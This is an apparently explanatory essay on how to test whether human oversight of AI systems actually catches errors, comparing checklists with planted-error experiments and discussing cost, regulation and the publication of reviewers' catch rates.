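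The two texts differ on what to do after a failed test. The policy brief proposes limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it does not prevent harm or makes it worse. The article proposes not using a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. Removing reviewers helps when the AI is good enough alone and the reviewers add errors. If the AI is unsafe alone and reviewers cannot correct it, the article's remedy fits better, because removing the reviewers would leave people exposed to the same unsafe system.

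The alternative to such tests is a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have had training. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that a checklist is cheap but that oversight may pass it without working. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need specialist staff, and their results may not apply in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment where the checklist result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. The draft European standard could reduce that problem if it specified what a test must measure.

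A provider cannot test the staff of future customers, so the law could require it to test the design on typical users, and require the deployer to run a smaller test on its own reviewers. At two minutes per output, a test with 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 right ones takes about 37 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing it. A large agency can easily spare that time. For a firm with one recruiter, it is a week's work, so small firms might need to share tests or rely on the provider's.

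Publishing test results would let outsiders judge them, but the results are sometimes secret. GAO left the TSA's planted-image and covert-test scores out of its public report because they were sensitive, classified or unreliable. The European Commission has published the results of its experiment with recruiters and bankers, and Texas publishes comparisons of machine and human essay scores, but neither reports the catch rate of reviewers overseeing an AI system in daily use. A hospital or benefits agency could publish that rate, the false-override rate and the number of cases behind each without revealing which errors it had planted.
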